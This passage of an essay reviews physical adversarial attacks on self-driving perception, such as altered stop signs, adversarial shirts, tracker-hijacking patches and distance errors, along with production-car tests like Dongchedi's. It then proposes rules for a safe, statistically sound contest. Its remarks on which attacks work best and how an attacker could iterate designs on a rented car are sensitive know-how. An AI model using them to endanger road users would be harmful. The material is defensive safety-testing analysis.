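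Other parts of the car may make up for the detector's error. A lidar can detect a person in a printed coat, though it helps less with a stop sign, which conveys its meaning mostly through colours and lettering. The planner may also slow the car for another reason, such as a junction ahead. The object appears larger to the camera as the car approaches, so a pattern that works at 40 metres may fail at 15, while there is still time to brake.

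### Why misses come in runs

Real misses are rarely independent from one frame to the next. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on how to argue that a perception system is safe, explains that errors caused by rain or snow can be treated as independent because the drops are in different places in each frame. It contrasts these with errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car, which recur in every frame because the surface stays the same. A printed coat also stays the same from frame to frame, as do the reflective strips in the IIHS night tests, where two of the three cars did not slow for the dummy in any run.

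The length of a run of missed detections can matter more than the overall detection rate. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Detecting the vehicle in more frames helped prevent collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect.

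*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example with a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after the detector misses it in nine frames in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. In a 62-frame approach, like the one in the earlier example, those 14 misses would be an attack success rate of only 23 per cent.

An attacker can also target the tracker. Jia and colleagues designed patches that delete a vehicle's box and create another slightly to the side. The tracker treats the new box as the same vehicle, calculates that it is moving sideways and keeps predicting that movement. When the attack stops, the real vehicle is too far from the prediction for the tracker to match the two. In 20 digitally altered driving clips, the attack needed two or three frames on average. With three frames, it worked nearly every time, while attacks that only hid the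 vehicle worked at most 25 per cent of the time.

Under the same settings, a parked car could seem to pull out and stay in the way for two seconds, which might cause an emergency stop. Hiding a real car this way is less effective, because the tracker adds it again after about 0.2 seconds. A car travelling at 13 metres a second covers only 2.6 metres in that time.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) follows a similar error through to a collision in the CARLA simulator. Two cars share their sensor data, and one falsifies its position by up to half a metre. The other car's software then places a stopped vehicle outside the car's lane, and the car doesn't brake. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact.

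### Stop signs at 25 to 35 mph

In 2023 Wang and colleagues, mostly at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether altered stop signs would make a complete driving system break the law. They used five combinations of three published attacks and four detectors. They put full-size printed signs beside a real road, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands.

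A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. Its software randomly deleted detections at the rates measured on the road. The car used a tracker, Apollo's planner and openpilot's speed control. Each decision affected what the car encountered next, which *AD²* calls closed-loop evaluation.

The attack success rates averaged about 45 per cent and reached 71 per cent, but none of the altered signs made the car run a stop sign. This table shows how often two of the detectors found the signs:

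| Distance | YOLOv2, ordinary sign | YOLOv2, altered sign | YOLOv5, ordinary sign | YOLOv5, altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% | 100% | 91% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0% | 99% | 88% |
| 25–30 m | 0% | 0% | 89% | 48% |
| 30–35 m | 0% | 0% | 52% | 4% |
| 35–40 m | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
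| 40–45 m | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 71 per cent is YOLOv2's average miss rate for the altered sign, but the attack caused very little of it. YOLOv2 couldn't find an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres either, and its miss rate for the ordinary sign, averaged in the same way, was 66 per cent. YOLOv5 missed the altered sign 41 per cent of the time and the ordinary one 26 per cent of the time.

The attack on YOLOv5 had an effect, but mostly beyond 25 metres. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, and the detector found the altered sign in nearly every frame when it was 10 to 20 metres away.

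Wang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the attacks' designers, who had simulated distance by training their patterns equally on signs of all sizes. A sign's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so it grows slowly while the car is far away and quickly as the car gets close. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is about *s* pixels wide is proportional to 1/*s*², so a car's camera records about four times as many frames with the sign near 40 pixels wide as near 80.

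The researchers redesigned the attacks to match these proportions. They also left out distances at which the car could no longer stop in time or the detector rarely finds even an ordinary sign. The new signs made the car break the law in about 70 per cent of runs. With YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the violation rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, although the attack success rate against the detector rose only from 41 to 62 per cent.

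The original result of no violations also depended on good brakes. When the researchers limited the car's braking to 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6, the old YOLOv5 sign caused violations at 35 mph in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with the settings of Autoware, another driving program.

Attacks using clothing worked better than those using signs. An adversarial T-shirt from 2020 led to collisions with the pedestrian in 47 per cent of runs, and a redesigned version did so in 82 per cent. Speed made a large difference. With YOLOv5, the original shirt led to collisions in none of the runs at 25 mph, 10 per cent at 30 mph and 60 per cent at 35 mph.

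These figures come from a simulated car that relied on its camera. The researchers added the shirts' patterns to the videos digitally and had white-box access to the detectors. Their collision table doesn't include an ordinary shirt, so the detectors' normal misses may account for some of the collisions. On the other hand, they deleted detections at random, so the misses were independent, which probably made the tracker more effective than it would be on a road.

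### When other modules overrule the network

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition for programs that drive a simulated car. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on three of its open-source entries, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changes to their code. The researchers had white-box access to each program's neural network and designed patches to lie on the road. Some patches were meant to stop the car, and others to make it leave its lane or miss a turn.

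The stopping patches worked against all three programs. The simulator's lighting effects bleached the patches' colours, so the researchers switched those effects off for the patches, which made the attack somewhat easier than it would be on a real road.

The steering attacks, tested on TCP and NEAT, all failed at first. The patches changed the networks' output direction, but both programs compare it with the direction of the next GPS point on the route and use the GPS direction if the two differ too much. Wong and colleagues then replaced the network's output with a constant left turn to simulate a perfectly successful attack, and the car still stayed in its lane.

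When the researchers switched off these rules in TCP, the patches steered the car out of its lane. NEAT kept turning correctly even without the rules, probably because of the controller that converts its planned path into steering. The researchers calculated from the routes alone that TCP's rules make steering attacks impossible in at least 30 per cent of locations in the simulated town.

A GPS rule can correct a wrong direction but not a wrong distance to the car in front. In 2025, Chen and colleagues measured such distance errors using openpilot's network and recorded drives, altering the part of each frame that showed the vehicle ahead. The most effective attack changed the estimated distance by an average of 34 metres when the vehicle was within 20 metres, and by about 8 metres when it was farther away. If the error made the vehicle seem farther off, one 15 metres ahead would appear to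 be nearly 50 metres away.

Errors matter most at this range, where the altered stop signs usually failed. But Chen and colleagues could compute a new pattern for every frame, while a printed sign has to work at every size. A real attacker would need access to the camera's data to do the same. The researchers also measured only the network's estimates on recordings, so the results don't show whether openpilot would have hit anything.

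An attack's strength on one task was a poor guide to its strength on another. Under the method that caused the 34-metre errors, a YOLOv8 detector still found 89 per cent of stop signs. Random noise, which hardly affected the distance estimates, lowered that to 63 per cent.

Defences had uneven effects too. Randomly altering the picture, for example by resizing it, cut the 34-metre error to 5 metres but caused errors of more than 20 metres in the opposite direction for vehicles 60 to 80 metres away.

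### Two pedestrians and a red flower

*Dynamic Deception* describes an attempt to make a simulated car stop for a sign that wasn't there. The team hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia, a flower with roughly the right colour and shape, and put it on pedestrians' T-shirts. Because a shirt is much smaller than a stop sign, they also split the picture between two people, with one standing slightly behind the other so that the halves lined up from the car's camera.

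In the static tests, the pedestrians stood by a junction. In the moving tests, they walked along the pavement at about the car's speed, which kept them in view for longer, and stopped before the road. The car's driving program, Simlingo, was the only one of 27 available programs that obeyed stop signs properly. An attack succeeded if the car came to a complete stop while the program reported a stop sign. The table gives the number of successes in ten runs.

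| Pedestrians' shirts | Standing | Moving |
|---|---|---|
| One person, whole pattern | 0 | 0 |
| Two people, half the pattern each | 0 | 5 |
| Two people, only the left half of the pattern | 0 | 3 |
| Two people, only the right half of the pattern | 0 | 2 |
| Two people, half of an ordinary camellia each | 0 | 3 |
| Two people, ordinary shirts | 0 | 1 |

A detection error may not make the car stop. With one pedestrian standing still, the pattern raised the program's stop-sign reports from about 10 per run to 18, but these reports never brought the car to a full stop. With two people walking, the car slowed gradually as it approached the junction, so further reports were more likely to make it stop.

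The evidence that movement matters is strong. Moving pairs stopped the car in 19 of 70 runs, and standing pairs in none of 70. These totals include two further tests with half an ordinary camellia.

The evidence that the computed pattern matters is much weaker. Even if it worked no better than the plain flower, a split of five to three or better in its favour would occur about one time in three. The pattern succeeded 33 per cent of the time on the public detector used to design it, against 1 per cent for the flower. In Simlingo's reports, however, the plain flower produced more stop signs per pedestrian than the pattern did. Two people in red floral shirts might therefore cause the same fault by accident, though in this test the fault led to an unnecessary stop and not a collision.

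### Altered signs and production cars

Tests on production cars have given very different results. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, which supplies electronics to carmakers, altered speed-limit signs for a test track in Israel. They couldn't inspect the car's software, so they designed about 1,500 signs to fool their own network. They displayed these on a television in front of a camera, tested the camera's pictures on a second network and printed some of the best signs.

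About 40 per cent of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap, at 30 to 70 km/h. A sign counted as a success if the car reported the false speed limit the researchers had chosen or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute, and as a failure if the car ignored it. The 40 per cent figure includes only signs that had already passed the selection, so a randomly chosen design would probably do much worse.

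The Irvine group tried to hide signs from production cars instead. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four 2023 and 2024 car models from major brands. They combined three published attacks with two public detectors and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph signs. They tested 30 combinations of car and altered sign, driving past the sign three times for each.

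In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign every time. In the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car model, it always failed. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in their designers' tests on unfamiliar detectors. The group reported its findings to the carmakers and did not publish which car was which.

The rate may be low partly because some cars store the signs they detect. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. A single short detection is enough for a sign to be stored, so hiding a sign is harder and faking one is easier.

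Suppose the car's approach consists of *m* periods, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds in each with probability *x*. Hiding a sign requires success in every period, which has probability *x*ᵐ, while faking one requires success in at least one period, which has probability 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ. If *x* is 50 per cent and there are five periods, the chance of hiding a sign is 3 per cent and the chance of faking one is 97 per cent. When Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of this calculation to the three hiding attacks, with white-box access, the success rates fell from 57, 87 and 48 per cent to 7, 45 and 5 per cent.

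Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The only car without memory recognised all six altered stop signs, and the only car that missed any had memory. Perhaps the attacks transferred badly to most of the cars' networks. The formula also assumes that the periods are independent, but the tests suggest they aren't, since each sign either worked on all three drives or on none.

The low test speed probably helped the cars as well. The group drove at 5 mph for safety, which gave each car six times as many chances to memorise a sign as it would have had at 30 mph. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of blocking each one would have a 66 per cent chance of blocking four in a row, but only an 8 per cent chance of blocking 24 in a row.

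In both studies a person drove, and the researchers recorded only what the car displayed or reported. The results therefore don't show how a car would have driven if it had acted on its own sign recognition.

### How much do a few failures matter?

Laboratory success rates greatly overstate how well an untested pattern would work on an unfamiliar car. They often include misses at distances that don't matter and misses that would have happened without the pattern. None of the studies above put a computed pattern in front of a production car that was driving itself, so the evidence that these patterns cause collisions comes from simulators.

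Needless stops also seem easier to cause than collisions. Wong and colleagues made all three programs stop the car, but their steering patches failed against TCP and NEAT while those programs' safety rules were on. Similarly, a car that remembers signs is easier to fool with a fake sign than by hiding a real one. Designers have good reasons to make a car stop when its information conflicts, but this makes needless stops easier for an attacker to cause, and an unexpected stop can lead to a rear-end collision.

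But the 6.67 per cent is an average over many signs and cars, and an attacker needs only one sign that works on one popular model, so it doesn't mean that an attacker would fail 14 times out of 15. Testing 14 signs on a car, including two ordinary ones, took the Irvine group a little over two hours. Someone could rent the car, try a dozen designs in an afternoon and keep the best. Three successes out of three don't prove that a sign always works, since a sign that works half the time would succeed in all three trials one time in eight, but the attacker could easily run more trials.

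That kind of attacker is a real danger if even a few designs cause system-level failures, however many others don't work. Contests also search by having many people try many designs and keeping the ones that work, so a winning entry's success rate is weak evidence of how often an ordinary pedestrian or sign would cause the same error.

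## What rules would make a contest on real cars safe and informative?

A contest on real cars would test the brakes, the tracker and every sensor, so it could settle questions that simulators leave open. But an entrant could easily win by luck, and someone could get hurt. No public contest of this kind seems to have taken place. The largest comparable event was a 2025 test in China, in which the organisers set all the tasks themselves.

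### Thirty-six cars and a boar

In July 2025 Dongchedi, a Chinese car-information platform owned by ByteDance, published videos of production cars driving themselves into staged hazards on public roads closed to traffic. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* explains that driver-assistance systems that follow a navigation route can't be switched on where there is no route. Contest organizers may therefore be unable to use an ordinary test track for the software they most want to test.

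Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) describes the six highway scenarios. In one, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stopped car. In another, an unlit car stood across two lanes at night, and in a third a boar darted across the road. The nine city scenarios included four child dummies that ran out in front of the car. ChinaEVHome's *Dongchedi’s ADAS Test Sparks Heated Debate* (2025) gives the totals:

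| Part | Cars | Scenarios | Runs | Passes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 36 | 6 | 183 | 44 | 24% |
| City | 26 | 9 | 233 | 103 | 44% |

No car passed every scenario. Eleven of the 26 cars tested in the city hit the children, and only a Tesla Model X avoided the boar. Fifteen models failed every highway scenario they attempted (Luo, 2025, *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response*).

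Running all 36 cars through all six highway scenarios would have taken 216 runs. Some cars dropped out because of damage, including a Mercedes that broke its radar sensor on the boar. For some of the harder scenarios, Dongchedi kept only the best-performing car of each brand. That saves time, but it makes those scenarios look easier than they would if every car had run them.

### Was the test fair?

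ChinaEVHome reports that critics complained that speed and following distance varied from car to car. Others alleged that testers had interfered or blocked sensors. The East is Read's *Don’t Fear Tesla’s Lead* describes accusations that Dongchedi favoured Tesla, whose cars passed five of the six highway scenarios. The state broadcaster CCTV first presented the test as a joint project, then removed its name from its post.

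Dongchedi replied that every car had faced standardised conditions, with one attempt per scenario, and that the results applied only to those scenarios. But Electrek mentions a second attempt for a Tesla Model 3, which had avoided the first city hazard by driving into a lane for bicycles and pedestrians.

The complaint about following distance is hard to judge without knowing how the distance was set. A crash is a fair result if the car's own software made it follow too closely, but the comparison is unfair if a tester chose a different distance for each car. Organisers could settle this by fixing the car's settings in advance and publishing its speed and distance from the hazard in every run.

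Allowing only one attempt is the more serious flaw. The two Teslas failed different highway scenarios, and a cheaper Aito passed a parked-truck scenario that the brand's top model failed. Electrek suspected that some systems had done unusually well or badly that day. If two identical cars each pass a scenario half the time, one run each will give different results half the time.

Driving software does seem to vary in this way. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) examined eight open autopilots for rationality and for determinacy, which is roughly the property of behaving the same way in the same situation. Most lacked these properties, which many test methods assume.

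A single run can miss even a purely mechanical fault. In October 2026 Dongchedi tested emergency braking from 100 km/h on three new Maextro V800 people carriers. According to Yeniçağ's *Test sürüşünde skandalla sonuçlanan kırılma*, the brake pedal bracket broke on all three, but only on the second, third and fourth attempts, so all three cars would have passed a test of one attempt each.

### How many runs does a winner need?

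Suppose a car fails to brake in 2 per cent of runs whatever the dummy is wearing, and 50 entrants get one attempt each. The probability that at least one of them beats the car is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

so nearly two contests in three would produce a "winner" whose costume did nothing.

The organisers can avoid this by using a first success only to qualify an entry for a second round, where the count restarts from zero. There they might test the costume five times and ordinary clothes five times, in random order. If the car fails in all five costume runs and in none of the others, luck is a poor explanation, because only one of the 252 ways to spread five failures over ten runs puts them all in the costume runs.

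The runs in ordinary clothes are the control. They should match the costume runs in speed, light, dummy and path, and alternate with them so that a setting sun affects both equally. Without a control, a car that often hits dummies anyway would make every costume seem effective. The Honda Accord in AAA's night test hit a dummy in ordinary clothes three times out of five, so a costume hit at the same rate would have shown no effect.

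An organiser who also wants to report that a costume doesn't work needs many more runs. If the car's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability is 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Thirty clean runs are therefore still consistent with a failure rate near 10 per cent, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single clean run, which was enough to pass Dongchedi's test, is consistent with a rate of up to 95 per cent by the exact formula.

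A confirmed trick proves that the car can fail, but its effect on road safety also depends on how often the car meets people dressed that way. In a hypothetical case, a winning coat makes the car fail 80 per cent of the time, and one pedestrian in 10,000 wears something similar. The coat then causes 0.8 failures per 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, while the car's ordinary 2 per cent failure rate causes about 200. An organiser could roughly estimate how common such clothing is by filming a few busy crossings and counting the people who resemble the winning entry.

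### Which car, and how much practice?

Results can change with the software, which may be why one Tesla stopped for the painted wall and another didn't. The organisers should record each car's model, hardware and software version, and block updates until the last run. They should also name the function under test. Euro NCAP's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) criticises Tesla because the name Autopilot may mislead people about what the system can do, and Mark Rober's critics objected that he had tested Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving.

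If a contest includes several models, the organisers should publish the rule for choosing them. In 2026 the British magazine Auto Express compared seven cars on a 60-kilometre route, and scores ranged from 8 out of 41 for the Leapmotor B10 to 39 for the BMW iX3. Infostart's *Az egyik autó megnyugtat, a másik felhúz* (2026) notes that nobody knows how the magazine picked the seven. Picking the best-selling models would be easy to defend, and buying them from ordinary dealers would stop a maker from supplying a specially prepared car.

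A contest could also buy a spare car and keep it sealed with the original software in case a maker disputes the result. After the brake test, Dongchedi bought three more V800s, had them sealed as samples and brought in a notary, according to 世界新聞網's *發實測影片後遭網暴 「懂車帝」擁5億用戶 不怕得罪車企*.

How much access entrants should have depends on what the contest is meant to find out. The organisers should give them no practice with the car if the aim is to learn what ordinary people might wear or carry. If the aim is to learn what a determined attacker could do, entrants should be allowed to try dozens of designs first, since an attacker could rent the same model. An entrant who owns the car might be tempted to practise on a public road with a friend as the pedestrian. The rules should disqualify anyone who does this, and the organisers should offer safer ways to practise, either with recordings from the car's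 windscreen position or in sessions with a car on a rack in front of a screen.

### What may entrants change?

Normal test protocols are designed to exclude the interference that contestants try to create. The basic-driving protocol of IVASA (2026), published on the website of the South-East Asian car-safety programme ASEAN NCAP, calls for a dry, flat surface with good grip, lanes 3.5 to 3.75 metres wide, and nothing on the site that could interfere with the sensors. A contest has to break the last rule, but it should keep the others so that any failure has one likely cause.

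I would allow clothes, bags, umbrellas, pushchairs and other things that people take across roads, and put computed patterns in a separate class with its own prize. A single prize would push everyone towards the patterns, which are weak evidence about accidents. The rules should ban lasers and bright lamps, which can hurt people's eyes, and forbid entrants to touch the car or cover its sensors.

The organisers then need to check that a human driver would have coped. The accounts of Dongchedi's test don't mention anybody driving the same scenarios by hand, so it is unclear whether a person would have avoided the boar either. Judges in the 2018 birds-and-bicycles contest looked at still pictures, but a driver has only a second or two to react. It would be better to show people film from the driver's seat at full speed and have them press a brake pedal. Some clips should show an empty road,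 because otherwise a judge could brake every time and always be right.

Even this check favours the human, since someone waiting for a pedestrian reacts faster than someone driving home from work. The best comparison would be with the same judges' reaction to a dummy in ordinary clothes. If they brake half a second later for the dummy in costume, the costume is partly hiding its wearer from people too.

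### What counts as a failure?

Counting collisions isn't enough. One car in Dongchedi's city test avoided a crash only because it got confused and stopped at the entrance to a roundabout. The Model 3 in the bicycle lane also hit nothing, though it might have hit a cyclist on an ordinary day.

Cars partially failed in several ways in an ADAC test from April 2026. According to Vezess' *Megvakul" a legtöbb modern autó, ha ez történik* (2026), six cars drove at 30 km/h towards a stationary mock car and a walking dummy in artificial fog, rain and low sun. The Tesla Model Y scored only 78 per cent, partly because it recognised obstacles and warned the driver but didn't brake, according to Avto.info's *100-odstotno delujoča asistenca ne obstaja*. The Mercedes CLA won with 92 per cent, but it once began braking for a pedestrian and released the brakes a second later. Vezess adds that it also made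 an emergency stop for an obstacle that wasn't there.

A warning can help a human driver but is useless in an empty robotaxi. The IVASA (2026) protocol for intelligent driving covers systems with a driver, so it gives some credit for warnings. A car that fails a task but warns the driver or asks them to take over gets 60 per cent of the marks for that test, and one that fails silently gets none.

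For a contest about pedestrians, the most useful single number is probably the car's speed when it hits the dummy. Organizers could instead raise the test speed until the car fails to stop. When the Chinese website PCauto did this, one car stopped for a dummy at 70 km/h but hit it at 80. This method gives each costume a score in km/h, but it takes many runs, and the last one always damages something unless the car reaches the track's top speed first.

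The contest should have a separate prize for making a car brake needlessly, and organizers should also run the car on an empty road as a control. Without the control, an entrant could win just because the car brakes at random.

### Keeping people out of the road

The pedestrian has to be a dummy, even at walking pace. In Dongchedi's city test, many of the cars kept going after hitting something until the test driver stepped in, and one drove off after running over a child dummy. So every run needs a trained driver or a remote stop that doesn't depend on the software under test. The crew should stand well outside any path the car could take, and not just beside the lane, because several cars in the highway test swerved before they braked.

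A dummy must also resemble a person to each sensor on the car. If it reflects radar too weakly, the car may miss it for a reason unrelated to the costume. The control runs would reveal this if they used the same dummy as the runs with the costume.

Bad weather is easier to repeat indoors. ADAC used a hall in Roding, Germany, where testers could set the density of the fog and the strength of the rain. A Nio with lidar, radar and cameras didn't react to obstacles there when visibility fell below 20 metres. Testing indoors at low speed also limits the damage, but it leaves out highway speeds, where an error has the worst consequences.

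Another way to reduce the danger is to replace part of the scene with a simulation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *METADV*, describe a platform called MetAdv that tests an attack in three stages:

1. The driving software runs entirely inside the CARLA simulator.
2. Real hardware joins the simulation, including a cockpit where a person can interrupt the driving system.
3. A real vehicle receives commands from the simulation through added hardware and responds to them.

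The platform includes 23 digital attacks and 10 physical attacks, which put camouflage on simulated objects. It can also use a language model to invent a dangerous road user and then add other vehicles that make a collision more likely. Liu and colleagues list five commercial vehicles that the platform supports, including models from Tesla, Xiaomi and XPeng.

A contest could cheaply test hundreds of entries in the simulator and try only the successful ones on a real car. This works only if results in the simulator reliably predict results on the car. Liu and colleagues report no test results, so it isn't known how often an attack that works in the simulator also works on the vehicle. An organiser could find out by testing 20 randomly chosen entries on the real car, regardless of how they did in the simulator. If several entries that failed in the simulator fool the car, the first stage is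 filtering out good entries.

MetAdv also records the driver's brain activity, eye movements and takeovers, and Liu and colleagues suggest judging a system's robustness by how often the driver takes over. I doubt this would work as a contest score, because nervous drivers take over sooner than trusting ones, so the count measures the driver as well as the car. The organisers could avoid this by having the same drivers do both the costume runs and the control runs, without telling them which was next.

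### Telling the maker, and testing again

The organisers should send a confirmed failure to the carmaker with everything needed to reproduce it: the costume, the software version, the speeds and the film of every run. A 90-day deadline before publication is common in software security, but it may be too short here because the carmaker has to collect pictures, retrain a network and check that the change hasn't harmed anything else. Draft Chinese rules from October 2026 would require full testing of software updates sent to cars over the internet, according to 香港01's *工信部等四部門整治汽車「速成車」現象 擬禁全隱藏門把手折疊屏*.

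The safety regulator should get the same file. After the V800 video, the maker called Dongchedji's test extreme and non-standard and offered owners a voluntary free upgrade instead of announcing a recall. 王 points out in *《政策解讀》百萬級豪車尊界制動踏板斷裂，讓內地加緊為「速成車」踩煞車* that the wording matters legally, because a recall obliges the company to report the defect, disclose how many cars it affects and accept supervision.

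Once the maker releases a fix, somebody has to repeat the test. Retesting only the winning coat isn't enough, because the maker may have trained the network on that coat and little else. The retest should include new coats that use the same principle, the ordinary clothes, and some costumes that the car handled correctly before, in case the update made it worse at those.

A label across every frame of a contest's film would make it harder to misrepresent. Annie Lab (2024), a fact-checking project in Hong Kong, investigated a clip from the PCauto test that people had shared as footage of a car running over a real person. Publishing raw measurements also helps resolve disputes about how a test was run. Some viewers accused Dongchedi's tester of stamping on the V800's brake with a force of 4,589 newtons. The platform explained that this figure was a ghost image on a display and that the true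 peak was 1,612 newtons.

### Does the maker have to agree?

An organiser who owns a car can generally drive it at a dummy on private land without the manufacturer's consent, but getting it has advantages. The manufacturer can supply logs that show whether the detector missed the dummy or the planner failed to respond to it, which an outsider can't tell. It can also watch the test, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

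In December 2023, several carmakers disputed Dongchedi's winter tests of battery range. The platform replied that every car had met uniform standards, according to Yicai Global's *Geely, Great Wall, and Aito Question Battery Life Tests*. It then held an open day, and DoNews' *懂車帝* reports that the carmakers who came accepted that the procedure and standards were uniform. The repeated range tests gave results close to the first ones.

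A maker's involvement becomes a problem if it can veto publication or withdraw the prize money. The alliance of car brands backed by Huawei ended its commercial dealings with Dongchedi after that row. Dongchedi could afford the loss because it doesn't depend on any one company's advertising, 世界新聞網 reports, but a small contest with a single sponsor probably couldn't.

### What the law allows

Holding the contest on closed ground avoids most of the legal trouble and most of the danger. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to put something on a road, or to interfere with a vehicle or traffic sign, without lawful authority or reasonable cause, if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. California's Vehicle Code forbids attaching material to an official sign without authority. It also forbids displaying imitation signs in view of a highway, though it's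 unclear whether a T-shirt with a stop sign on it would count. An entrant who tests stickers at a public junction therefore takes a legal risk as well as endangering other people.

False GPS signals are a problem even on private land, because transmitting on those frequencies generally requires a licence and the signal can travel beyond the site. Contests should restrict these attacks to a simulator or to a cable connected directly to the receiver.

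Publishing the results may be restricted too. Chinese rules on online product reviews, issued in June 2026, require anyone who tests a product's functions or performance to use an accredited laboratory, and forbid using different methods to compare similar products. In November, bloggers reported that the platform Dongchedi had stopped accepting comparison videos and now required accreditation for tests. Dongchedi confirmed that it had updated its rules for some content to comply, but called many of the online claims false (潘, 2026, *懂车帝回应“不再发布对比测试内容*). The reported terms also cover results from measuring instruments (东方财富网, 2026, *尊界制动测试风波后，懂车帝测评规则调整再引关注*).

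Dongchedi's critics asked in 2025 for a single method for all cars, and requiring one would improve most tests. The accreditation rule is more of an obstacle to a public contest because an approved laboratory would have to do the driving, although amateurs could still design the costumes.

### One possible format

The following example contest uses invented numbers. It tests whether everyday clothes and props can keep one production car from braking for a pedestrian in daylight.

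1. The organisers buy two cars of the same model and block software updates. They make 60 runs at 40 km/h towards a crossing dummy in ordinary clothes. If the car stops every time, its normal failure rate is probably below 5 per cent. If it doesn't, they lower the speed and start again.
2. Fifty entrants each send in one costume or prop that an adult could wear or carry across a road. They can practise on a public detector and on recordings from the car's position.
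3. Twenty licensed drivers watch film of each costume from the driver's seat, mixed with film of empty roads. An entry stays in if at least 18 of them press the brake before the car is within 9 metres of the dummy, roughly its braking distance at that speed.
4. Each remaining entry gets one run. The car fails if it hits the dummy at more than 10 km/h.
5. Every entry that makes the car fail gets 20 new runs, ten with the costume and ten with ordinary clothes, in random order and divided equally between the two cars. To win, it needs at least eight failures with the costume and at most one without.
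6. The organisers tell the maker and the regulator at once. They publish after 90 days, or earlier if a fix is ready, and then test the updated car.

If a costume has no effect, its chance of meeting both conditions in step 5 is below 1 in 1,000, whatever the car's own failure rate. Fifty costumes with no effect would produce a false winner less than 5 per cent of the time. A costume that makes the car fail in nine runs out of ten would win slightly more than 80 per cent of the time. With five finalists, the contest needs at most 210 runs on the track, somewhat more than IIHS made in its night tests.

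The high bar protects against lucky wins but misses moderate dangers. A costume that makes the car fail three times in ten has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of winning, although nobody would accept that failure rate on a road. Publishing the counts for every finalist would help, but step 4 would already have eliminated 70 per cent of such costumes. Giving each entry three attempts at that step would let about two-thirds of these costumes through, but would require up to 100 extra runs.

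The format would also have missed the worst result of the IIHS tests, because reflective strips cause trouble in headlights and these runs take place by day. A stiff dummy can't crawl, hop or shuffle under a coat, so testing the tricks that won in Bristol would require a different dummy. If all 50 entries fail to fool the car in step 4, the organisers will have only one clean run per costume, which is almost no evidence that any one costume is safe to wear.
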